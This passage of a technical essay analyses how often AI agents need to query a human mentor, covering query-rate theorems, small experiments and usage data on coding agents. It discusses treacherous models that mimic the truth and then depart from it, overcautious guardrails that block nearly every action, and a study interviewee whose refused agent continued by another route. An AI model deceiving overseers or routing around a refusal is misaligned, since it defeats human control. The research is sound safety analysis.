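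Christiano and Cohen disagreed about how large that ratio is. Christiano wrote that if models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising for the honest model to take 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The ratio would then be around $2^{100}$, which would mean about $10^{30}$ queries. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

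Cohen also pointed out that a single treacherous model causes only one query, even if it has many times the true model's weight. Christiano replied that if a treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, padding it with useless bits gives about $2^{100}$ variants. Cohen accepted this but still expected many of the variants to err at the same few important moments, when one query would deal with all of them. Christiano doubted that competent treacherous models would be so easy to catch.

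Nobody has measured the ratio, and the argument can't be settled without some idea of it. Christiano noted that if most of the progress happens in a logarithmic phase, then that phase needs a theorem. Cohen agreed, but feared that the only way to formalize his reasoning might be to add it as an assumption.

A fixed deadline helps the operator somewhat, because models that err only after the deployment ends cause no queries during it. Cohen made a similar point when he said that he cares about the long-run share of steps with a query, and that mere delay can count as a win. But a million models, far fewer than $2^{100}$, are enough to force a query at every step of a million-step deployment if their errors are spread evenly over it.

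Vanessa Kosoy sketched a different rule with a better query count, for mentors who don't act at random and have two actions to choose from. The agent needs two numbers in advance, a lower limit $w$ on the weight of the truth and an upper limit $m$ on the combined weight of all malign models. It acts alone if no surviving model objects, or if one action leads by more than $m$ in total weight, so that the malign models can't have decided the outcome. Otherwise it queries. Early queries halve the surviving weight, and later ones each remove at least one model of weight $w$ or more, so the total is roughly

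$$\log_2\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m}{w}.$$

With $m$ at 1% and $w$ at one in a million, that is about 7 plus 10,000 queries. Christiano accepted that this answers the question for predictable mentors. For mentors who act partly at random, he expected the second term to become $(m/w)^2$, which would be 100 million queries with the same numbers. He thought there was a significant chance that $m/w$ is $2^{100}$ or more.

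### The price of precision

Christiano's second question was about accuracy. He suggested that if an operator wants the chance of catastrophe to be at most $1+\varepsilon$ times what it would be with the mentor in control, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon$. Cohen doubted that slower growth was possible, though he hadn't convinced himself. He hadn't proved any guarantee of this form, but he was 75% confident that the obstacle was his proof technique and that the algorithm could satisfy such a guarantee.

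A factor of $1/\varepsilon$ can come from the imitator's rule. Suppose the mentor never takes a certain dangerous action, and a rival model assigns it a probability of 1%. Each query in which she does something else reduces the rival's odds by only 1%. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ and equal starting weights, the imitator needs about 3,200 queries to drop the rival. If the rival assigns the action a probability of 0.1%, the imitator needs about 32,000.

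These queries are rare, however, because the two models disagree by only one percentage point. The imitator queries on 1% of steps, so the 3,200 queries are spread over about 320,000 steps. Very small differences between models therefore lead to many queries in total, but they don't make the agent useless in the meantime. Christiano was concerned about schemes in which many imitated people consult one another, where $\varepsilon$ may have to be as small as one divided by the number of people.

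### Other small tests

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested a similar kind of caution without a mentor in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their agent chooses among ten arms of a slot machine. It knows ten yes-or-no features of each arm but has to learn which of them add to the reward, so there are 1,024 hypotheses. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The experiment covered 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

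One of their guardrails keeps hypotheses by the same rule as the imitator and blocks an action if any kept hypothesis assigns too high a probability to harm. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as a simple guardrail that averages over all the hypotheses, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

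The theorem behind the guardrail requires an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-5}$ for 99% confidence, which is at the cautious end. The short episodes are part of the problem. Two hypotheses that differ in one feature typically take about 46 steps to separate at that $\alpha$, even if nothing is blocked, but each episode lasts only 25 steps, so the experiment ends during the transient phase. The travel agency imitator would have looked just as helpless if it had been stopped after 25 requests. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem and suggest a mentor as a possible remedy.

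A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a tractable version of Cohen and Hutter's pessimist, with Cohen as their adviser. Their code project, *Pessimistic Agents*, replaces the agent's world-models and mentor-models with a distribution over estimates of each action's long-run value. In *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, the team reports that their trained agent outperformed its mentor, avoided unsafe outcomes with high probability, and eventually stopped asking for help, although Cohen and Hutter never proved that the questions stop.

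More recent work suggests that caution and asking for help can be practical. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Tu Trinh, Ben Plaut and two co-authors, 2024) studies agents whose learned goal stops matching the intended one in new situations. According to a summary by CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the paper's answer to whether asking for help solves this problem is "mostly yes", though current methods have substantial weaknesses. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an agent's caution according to how uncertain its estimates of danger are. This reduced safety violations by about 40% while keeping rewards competitive or better. The result concerns caution in general and includes no query rate.

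The travel agency example shows that an agent with a bound of $10^{50}$ steps may need help on only 4% of requests. We can't assume the same figure for a hospital or a road, because it depends on having a short list of models that includes the true one, and on the wrong models' errors showing up early. The earlier imitation experiments that Cohen and colleagues review, several of which found that agents needed few demonstrations, all used environments that restart. In such an environment, a driving agent can find out that its model is wrong by crashing, because it gets a new car after every crash.

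With neural networks, a low query rate can even be a bad sign. The obvious substitute for a list of models is an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. A commenter on Cohen's post worried that these networks may share errors. Cohen agreed, and said he claims a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. If all the networks are wrong in the same way, they don't disagree, so the agent doesn't ask for help. A test therefore has to measure how often the agent went wrong without asking, as the travel agency experiment did by counting the clients who quit.

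## How much do stronger assumptions shorten the wait?

The travel agency imitator learned quickly under favourable conditions, and two lines of work assume similar conditions in their theorems. Vanessa Kosoy assumes a finite list of possible worlds and a mentor who never makes an irreparable mistake. Benjamin Plaut and his co-authors need no such list, but they assume that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The resulting waits are short for very small problems and grow steeply with problem size.

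### A mentor who never enters a trap

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the world is one of $N$ candidates. Each is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each also comes with a model of the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor.

The mentor must be "$\epsilon$-sane", which means that he never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state he takes one of the best long-run actions with probability above $\epsilon$. This requires little skill. In a world without traps, even a mentor who acts at random is $\epsilon$-sane, and the agent can then do much better than he does.

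The agent starts with equal belief in all $N$ candidates. At regular intervals it draws one at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that candidate. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every candidate it still considers. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates the step and observes the mentor's action. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards any candidate whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. If it discards the candidate it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

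In the two-door world, the agent would draw one candidate, notice that the mentor would never open that door if the other candidate were true, and delegate to the mentor.

The agent can't delegate very often, because it delegates only when the mentor's choice will be informative. Kosoy proves that each delegation is worth, on average, at least

$$\eta\,\ln\left(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon-1}\right)\ \text{nats}$$

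of information about which candidate is true, and there are only $\ln N$ nats to learn. With ten candidates, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this allows about 6,100 delegations on average, however long the agent runs. The calculation leaves out the chance that the agent wrongly discards the true candidate, which is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 9%. Cutting that chance to 1% raises the limit to about 55,000 delegations.

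### The sixth power of the number of worlds

Kosoy measures regret as the share of value lost, between 0 and 1, against the best policy from the very first step. An agent that falls into a trap therefore pays for it in full. Her Corollary 1 is that, in every candidate world,

$$\text{regret} < C\left[N^6 \ln N\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar t+1)(1-\gamma)\right]^{1/4}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar t$ measures how many steps' worth of reward the agent can lose to a repairable mistake. The constant $C$ is the same for every problem, but the paper doesn't give its value.

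The table shows how long the agent's horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, has to be under the formula when there are two actions, $C = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar t = 9$.

| Candidate worlds | Steps before the bound rules anything out | Steps before regret is at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,300 | 53 million |
| 10 | 280 million | $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 100 | $5.5 \times 10^{14}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{18}$ |

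At one step per second, the middle column runs from an hour and a half to about 17 million years. The last column is always 10,000 times the middle one because of the fourth root. For a list as long as the travel agency's, with its 531,441 models, the bound would rule nothing out until around $10^{37}$ steps had passed.

Most of this wait comes from requiring a guarantee for each candidate separately. Kosoy first bounds the regret averaged over all $N$ candidates, then multiplies that bound by $N$ to cover the worst one. Without the multiplication, $N^6$ becomes $N^2$, and the wait for ten candidates falls from 280 million steps to about 28,000, which is less than eight hours. An operator who really considers the candidates equally likely can use the averaged bound.

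The agent also has to know $\gamma$ in advance. Its threshold $\eta$ and its interval length both depend on how far ahead it is meant to look, so the same agent can't improve just by running for longer. Kosoy acknowledged the other limitation in a debate with Cohen, where she pointed out that when the parameters are unknown, one knows a rate "without having a quantitative bound". This applies to her own corollary until someone works out $C$. An operator knows that regret shrinks with the fourth root of the horizon, but the dates in the table could all shift by the same large factor.

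### Learning from similar cases

A list of candidate worlds is hard to write for a hospital. Plaut and colleagues replace it with an assumption about similarity, which they call local generalization. At each step the agent sees an input $x$, described by $n$ numbers, and either acts or queries the mentor. As before, the payoffs are survival chances that multiply together, and the agent never observes them. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$ and $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the payoff of action $a$, then for any other input $x'$

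$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The left-hand side is what the agent loses by copying the mentor's decision from a different case. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-ray spots, one of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm, that are equally dense and in the same place. If a doctor can safely ignore the smaller one, the same decision is probably safe for the larger one. With $L = 0.1$ per millimetre, copying the decision lowers the survival probability by at most 1 percentage point.

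Their first theorem shows that local generalization alone is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that queries at a sublinear rate becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the deployment gets longer, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the inputs are independent random draws between 0 and 1.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the answer in one section tells the agent nothing about the others. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 queries in a million steps, and take $f = 100{,}000$. At least nine sections in ten never contain a query, so the agent guesses there and is wrong about half the time. With $L = 1$, a wrong action costs $1/(4f)$ on average, and the total over $T$ steps is roughly

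$$\frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4f} = \frac{T}{8f} = 1.25.$$

The chance of surviving all million steps is then about $e^{-1.25}$, or 29%. If the number of queries keeps growing as $T^{2/3}$, the same estimate gives 2% for a billion steps and about four in a million for a trillion steps.

The dangerous world differs with deployment length, and its sections are finer the longer the agent runs. So the theorem doesn't describe a single world in which every agent eventually fails. In any one of these worlds, an agent that had queried once in every section would be safe from then on. The danger arises because the mentor's rule may be arbitrarily intricate, whereas real doctors don't reverse their advice a hundred thousand times from one end of a scale to the other.

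### When is a mentor's rule learnable?

Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor follows a rule from a known class, one that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of how hard a class is to learn is its Littlestone dimension $d$, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The adversary picks the inputs and reveals the right answer after each guess, but his answers must all fit a single rule in the class. For a class of 1,024 rules, $d$ is at most 10, because the learner can guess with the majority of the remaining rules, and each mistake then removes at least half of them.

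Some very simple classes fail this test. One example is the class of rules "treat the patient if the reading is above some cut-off", where the cut-off can be any number between 0 and 1. The adversary can choose a reading in the middle of the interval where the cut-off may still lie and declare the learner's guess wrong. He can repeat this forever, so $d$ is infinite.

For such classes, a second version of the theorem uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For cut-offs, it is 1. This version requires the inputs to be smooth, meaning that no region of inputs is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely. Smoothness prevents an adversary from targeting an exact reading.

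Neither assumption replaces local generalization. Plaut and colleagues also prove that without local generalization, catastrophe is unavoidable in the worst case, even with a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

### The rate of asking in one, five and ten dimensions

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar inputs. The learner proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar past case in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that case is farther than some radius $r$ from the current input, the agent queries the mentor and copies his action. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The agent also queries the mentor at random, with a small fixed probability on every step, because the learner improves only by seeing his answers.

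Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, revised the algorithm and improved its query rate. In the two versions, the bounds grow or shrink as these powers of $T$, leaving out logarithms:

| | Queries | Total extra chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ |
| Revised algorithm | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ |

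The revised version queries the mentor less often, but its bound on the danger shrinks slightly more slowly. The following query rates are the number of queries divided by $T$, with all hidden constants set to 1.

| Numbers in the input | Algorithm | $T = 10^4$ | $T = 10^6$ | $T = 10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original | 22% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 1 | revised | 10% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | original | 66% | 53% | 39% |
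| 5 | revised | 46% | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | original | 80% | 72% | 61% |
| 10 | revised | 66% | 53% | 39% |

With the revised algorithm, the query rate reaches 10% in a deployment of $10^{2n+2}$ steps. That is 10,000 steps for one number, $10^{12}$ for five and $10^{22}$ for ten.

The spot checks alone reach these rates, whereas the agent might do much better than the upper bounds in earlier sections. An agent that runs for a million steps on five-number inputs is designed to query at random on 32% of steps, and unfamiliar inputs can only add to that. The hidden constants affect only these additional queries.

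The spot checks don't become rarer during the run either, even if the agent learned the mentor's rule perfectly on the first day. Their probability depends on the planned length of the deployment and stays constant throughout. "The query rate goes to zero" here means that an agent built for a longer deployment asks on a smaller share of its steps. Within a single deployment, only the queries about unfamiliar inputs decline.

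### How safe is the agent in the meantime?

The safety side of the revised bound is much more concrete. With a Littlestone dimension of $d$ and $k$ spot checks in $T$ steps, the learner proposes a wrong action at most $dT/k$ times on average. The agent acts on a wrong proposal only if the mentor took the same action in a case within distance $r$, so by local generalization each mistake costs at most $Lr$. The total extra chance of catastrophe is therefore at most

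$$L\,r\,d\,\frac{T}{k}.$$

This guarantee has no hidden constants. With one-number inputs, $d = 10$, $L = 0.1$ and a million steps, the algorithm makes about 31,600 spot checks and uses a radius of 0.001. It acts wrongly at most about 316 times, and the extra chance of catastrophe over the whole run is at most 3.2%. With five-number inputs, the limit on that extra chance is 32%.

An operator can also choose $k$ and $r$ differently. With 10,000 spot checks and a radius of 0.0001, the limit on the extra danger falls to 1%. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, covering that range at the smaller radius takes roughly 20,000 more queries for two actions, so the agent still queries on about 3% of steps in total. For a problem this small, the theory describes an agent that someone might want to use.

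The same settings fail in five dimensions because the number of cases needed to cover the space grows as $1/r^n$, which is $10^{20}$ for $r = 0.0001$ and $n = 5$. The agent would treat almost everything as unfamiliar. That count assumes that inputs can appear anywhere in the space. If they instead fall into a hundred tight clusters, a few hundred queries would make them all familiar.

The original algorithm is also hard to run. It keeps a weight for every rule in a finite set that approximates the mentor's class, and with $d = 10$ and a million steps that set can contain around $10^{54}$ rules. Plaut and colleagues hope that known shortcuts from ordinary online learning will work here too.

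### Adding reward to survival

An operator wants an agent to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The 2025 extension shows that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets, with sublinear regret and sublinear queries. The original paper had left this question open.

The proof has three stages. The first turns a learner that sees every right answer into one that sees them only in spot checks. The second adds the test for unfamiliar inputs. The third shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns high reward. This works because the agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The safety bound therefore holds for every permitted payoff function at once, and Plaut and colleagues can choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving into particular states.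 An agent that is "safe" for all of these payoffs visits roughly the same states as its mentor and collects roughly the same reward.

Regret grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in this setting, so the average shortfall per step shrinks at the same rate as the frequency of queries. The revised rows of the table above apply to both, apart from the constants. For inputs with more than two numbers, regret grows faster than the rate of roughly $T^{5/6}$ for Ebtekar and Cohen's general agent. However, the extension uses a stricter measure, which runs the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state, so an early disaster counts against the agent at every later step.

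### Does the agent need to know when it will stop?

Both algorithms take $T$ as an input, but both papers note that the standard doubling trick removes this requirement. The agent plans for, say, a thousand steps, then restarts and plans for two thousand, then four thousand, and so on. Doubling keeps the number of queries sublinear, but it can't make the total danger tend to zero.

This is because, if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent's total extra chance of causing one can only rise during a run. Across deployments, that total tends to zero as the planned length $T$ increases only because an agent with a longer planned run is more careful from the start. An agent that doesn't know $T$ behaves the same way whatever $T$ turns out to be, so its total can't fall as $T$ increases.

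The doubling trick does keep the total below a fixed limit. With one-number inputs, each phase's limit is about 0.84 times the previous one, so over an endless run the limits add up to about 6.3 times the first. If the first phase is a million steps long and has the 3.2% limit from the earlier example, the limit for the whole run is about 20%. Reducing that to 1% takes a first phase of about 160 billion steps.

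In a world with traps, this remaining danger permanently lowers the agent's expected reward. An agent with a 1% chance of having fallen into a trap where it earns nothing loses, on average, 1% of the reward at every later step, and further learning cannot reduce that loss.

### What each result assumes

| | *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* | Plaut and colleagues, survival only | Plaut and colleagues, with reward |
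|---|---|---|---|
| World | One of $N$ listed models with finitely many states | Any sequence of inputs, if similar inputs are similarly safe | Infinitely many states and irreversible actions, if similar states are similarly safe |
| Mentor | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Follows a fixed rule from a learnable class | Follows a fixed rule from a learnable class |
| Benchmark | Best possible policy | Mentor | Mentor |
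| What it counts | Lost reward and queries | Extra chance of catastrophe and queries | Lost reward and queries |
| Planned length | Needed, through $\gamma$ | Needed for the danger to vanish | Needed for the danger to vanish |

The mentor's role differs more than the table shows. Kosoy's agent treats anything the mentor might do as safe, so the mentor must avoid every trap but can be mediocre at everything else. Plaut's agents only try to match the mentor. The mentor may make mistakes, but the agents will make the same ones and never learn to do better. Plaut and colleagues therefore argue that people should employ a mentor who is almost always safe, and perhaps avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

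The extension also describes Kosoy's regret bound as growing linearly with the number of states. Her Corollary 1 doesn't contain that number explicitly, although $\bar t$ may well be larger in a world with more states. Her bound is impractical because of the number of candidate worlds.

### Could a robot or a language model meet these conditions?

A robot arm that lifts one of ten known loads comes close to Kosoy's setting, since ten candidate models might be enough. The setting also requires a perfect mentor, which is harder to find. If a human operator makes an irreparable mistake once in 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one over 6,100 delegations is about 46%. The agent would also conclude that the mistaken action was safe, because it treats the mentor's actions as proof of safety.

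Local generalization suits a robot fairly well. Two arm positions a millimetre apart usually require the same movement, and a larger $L$ allows for sudden changes where they don't, such as at the edge of a table. But describing six joints takes 12 numbers, a position and a speed for each. At ten decisions per second, a billion steps take about three years, and the revised algorithm would still query on at least 45% of them.

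A language-model agent fits much less well. If 1,000 numbers describe its situation, the revised algorithm spot-checks 99% of a billion steps. Similar text can also call for opposite decisions, such as "delete the old backup" and "delete the only backup". Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the right encoding, only how far the current input is from earlier ones. They consider this easier than building the encoding, but leave open whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure the right distance.

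Assuming a learnable class can give a weak guarantee when the class is large. Suppose a network with a billion 16-bit weights could represent the mentor's rule. There are finitely many such networks, so the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, but the best simple upper bound on it is 16 billion. With that bound, the limit of $dT/k$ mistakes is vacuous until the agent has made more than 16 billion spot checks. The true dimension may be far lower, and pretraining would presumably help, but in the theorem the agent starts with no prior knowledge. Assuming smooth inputs instead is risky for an agent that reads web pages and emails, since an attacker can choose the exact wording.

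Some newer work instead studies a narrower problem. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers based on language models. For each input, the classifier either calls a costly expert or guesses and gets no feedback. The inputs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, not chosen by an attacker, and each decision is a label rather than a step in a longer plan. For agents that act, Plaut and colleagues listed applications to reinforcement learning and language models as future work in their 2025 conference slides.

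## What does asking for help cost in practice?

The travel agency imitator made 487 queries in 32,768 steps. Answering them would take its mentor six and a half minutes at 0.8 seconds each, or 65 hours at eight minutes each. The theorems concern only the number of queries, so they don't distinguish between these cases.

### A break-even rule

Suppose each step the agent takes by itself saves a person $s$ minutes, and each query costs $c$ minutes, including the time it takes to drop other work and understand the problem. If a share $q$ of the steps are queries, the average gain per step is $(1-q)s - qc$. This is positive only if

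$$q < \frac{s}{s+c}.$$

With $s = 2$ and $c = 8$, the agent saves time only if its query rate is below 20%. An agent that queries with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ has an average query rate of about $1.5\,T^{-1/3}$ over its first $T$ steps, which falls below 20% after about 420 steps. The operator's net loss is largest at step 125, when the agent has taken about two hours more of the operator's time than it has saved.

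The travel agency imitator queried on 1.5% of its steps, but it can save its mentor work only on the roughly 12,300 steps when a client made a request. It queried on about 4% of those, so it is worth having if a query takes the mentor less than about 24 times the effort saved when the imitator handles a request alone. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does much worse by this measure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it still hands over 26% of its steps to the mentor around step one billion, although its long rollouts spare the mentor some switching between tasks.

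The rule assumes that the agent's own steps contain no mistakes. If 1% of them contain a mistake that takes 100 minutes to fix, the average saving drops from 2 minutes to 1. If 2% do, the agent saves nothing, however rarely it asks. A query can also hold up the task. If the agent waits an hour for each answer, and an hour's delay counts the same as an hour of somebody's work, then $c$ rises from 8 minutes to 68.

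| Situation | Break-even query rate | Steps until the average rate falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| $s = 2$, $c = 8$ | 20% | about 420 |
| 1% of autonomous steps cost 100 extra minutes | 11% | about 2,500 |
| Each query delays the task by an hour | 2.9% | about 145,000 |

If the agent makes mistakes only at the start, later savings can eventually make up for them. In the first row, a single early mistake that loses 40 hours of work moves the break-even point from step 420 to about step 2,600. But if the mistake leads into a trap, there may be no later savings.

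Some tasks lose much of their value at the first interruption. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that when a coding agent asks for approval of every file change and command, its user can't start a large task and walk away. To have an even chance of finishing 500 steps without a query, an agent needs a query probability below about 0.14% per step. On the $t^{-1/3}$ schedule, the probability takes about 375 million steps to fall that low. A customer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. without approvals and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. If the agent had needed approval, it would have stopped at its first request until someone was awake to answer.

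### Hours of watching

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured the human labour in an early safety experiment. A person watched an agent learn to play Atari games at reduced speed and blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe. In Pong, for example, the person stopped the agent from moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. After about four hours, a neural network called the Blocker, which had learned to imitate the person's decisions, took over.

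They calculate the human time as the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe and by the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong this was

$$0.8\ \text{seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}.$$

The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

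With this method, a careful agent takes longer to supervise than a reckless one. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many rooms, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

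They suggest letting the person rest while the agent is in familiar or safe territory, which is close to what a mentor-querying agent does. But they add that a rule for when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

*Look Before You Leap* (2021) reduced the labour of oversight in simulated control tasks in another way, by collecting examples of danger faster. The agent sometimes started near the obstacle, and it received no penalty for collisions, so that it wouldn't learn to avoid them too soon. An operator could hardly steer a real robot towards danger for this purpose. Each judgment took about 0.1 seconds. Oversight lasted about three hours for two of the tasks, including a simulated robot arm, and about five hours for a simulated four-legged robot.

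Human help in the Atari experiments stopped when the Blocker was accurate enough to replace the person, not because the agent had become safe. Even after mastering Pong, the agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every hundred games, because its network periodically forgot how bad catastrophes were. Its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The Bayesian agents in the theorems never forget evidence, so their guarantees don't account for an agent that needs help again because it has forgotten.

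### How often do today's agents ask?

Coding agents based on language models consult a person in two main ways. They ask clarifying questions when they lack information, and they ask for permission to run a command they have already chosen. A clarifying question is fairly close to a mentor query, since the person's answer determines what the agent does. A permission request only lets the person veto the command, so the person needs the harder skill of recognising a dangerous action.

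Clarifying questions are rare. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one prompt. Prompts led to about nine tool calls each across the whole dataset, so the agent asked roughly one question for every 300 actions, and both rates are far below 20%.

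The developers corrected the agent much more often than it asked them questions. They interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its work in 45.7%. If we count these corrections as queries, the query rate is about 50%. At that rate, the agent saves time only if a correction takes less time than an uncorrected turn saves. An agent can therefore have a low query rate because it leaves its user to notice the problems.

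Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more favourable results. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Baumann and colleagues point out that their figure for how often the agent stops on its own is much lower. The developers they studied may not be typical users, while Anthropic relied on Claude to classify the sessions, so it's hard to say which figure is more accurate.

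Anthropic also reports that when Claude Code stops, 35% of the time it is to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 12% of the time it is to get a password or some other form of access. Learning can't fully remove such questions, because a new project brings new preferences and new passwords. In the theorems, the mentor follows a single policy that the agent can eventually predict. A deployed agent's query rate may instead level off at a rate set by how often its tasks require new information that only the user has.

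### Are the questions worth asking?

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. They limited the number of optional questions and measured the burden on the user. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable. Another language model judges both. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgment of which was more work matched this measure 75% of the time.

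Without a limit on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the attention required from users by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of their reward. Averaged over the three limits, the reward fell from 49.4 to 44.7 points out of 100, and the attention required fell by more than half. Zhang and colleagues express the break-even point as the reward a user would give up to save one unit of attention. The limit is the better choice for users who value attention more than that.

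Models that asked more questions did not necessarily gain more from them. The two most efficient models gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any of the others. Agents wasted fewer questions when they checked each one against a memory of what the user had already said, which reduced the attention they used by another 13%. This is a modest form of the learning that the theorems describe, but the memory lasts only one session.

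The imitator asks for help when plausible models disagree, and a coding method called ClarifyGPT works similarly. *CONTRA* (2026) describes ClarifyGPT as writing several candidate programs and asking a question when the programs behave differently. It asks many unnecessary questions, because programs can differ in ways that don't matter to the user. Agents that rely on their own judgment often fail to ask questions they need to ask.

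In Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading coding agents solved complex tasks when they had all the information but did badly when some of it was missing or contradictory. With further training, a model with 32 billion parameters learned to ask better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over to other subject areas. This is good evidence that an agent can learn when to ask. However, the model learned this in a separate training phase, while the agents in the theorems learn from the mentor during deployment.

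### Why do people step in less often over time?

People may help an agent less and less for at least three reasons: the agent has learned, its users trust it more, or they have stopped checking. The theorems describe only the first, so an operator can't conclude from this alone that the transient phase is ending.

The best sign of improvement comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in their Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If people had merely stopped checking, the success rate would probably not have risen. But new models came out during those months, and the staff had time to learn to give better instructions, so we can't conclude from these figures that an agent needed less help because of the help it had already received.

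Claude Code's users as a whole seem to change more than the agent does. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Anthropic calls the gradual rise a sign of growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may just be changing a default they never wanted. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, which could explain part of the rise.

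Anthropic argues that these users still pay attention, because their interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns. In this account, experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, although they may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that interruption rates were stable over time in their data, so neither source shows interruptions declining after an initial period.

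Permission requests give clearer evidence that people stop checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. Plans may contain more to object to, though it also seems likely that people read them more carefully.

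Many users have changed their settings so that the agent asks for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These settings would lower the logged rate of permission requests even if the agent had learned nothing.

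*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns tool makers not to read repeated approvals as trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit.

### What if the mentor is busy?

In the theorems, the mentor answers before anything else happens. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a more realistic case in which several agents share one person. The person is available in each period with some fixed probability and can answer only one question at a time. Their model has separate penalties for the delay, the interruption and the time it takes to answer. If the person has a one-in-ten chance of being available in each period, even a single agent waits ten periods on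 average for an answer.

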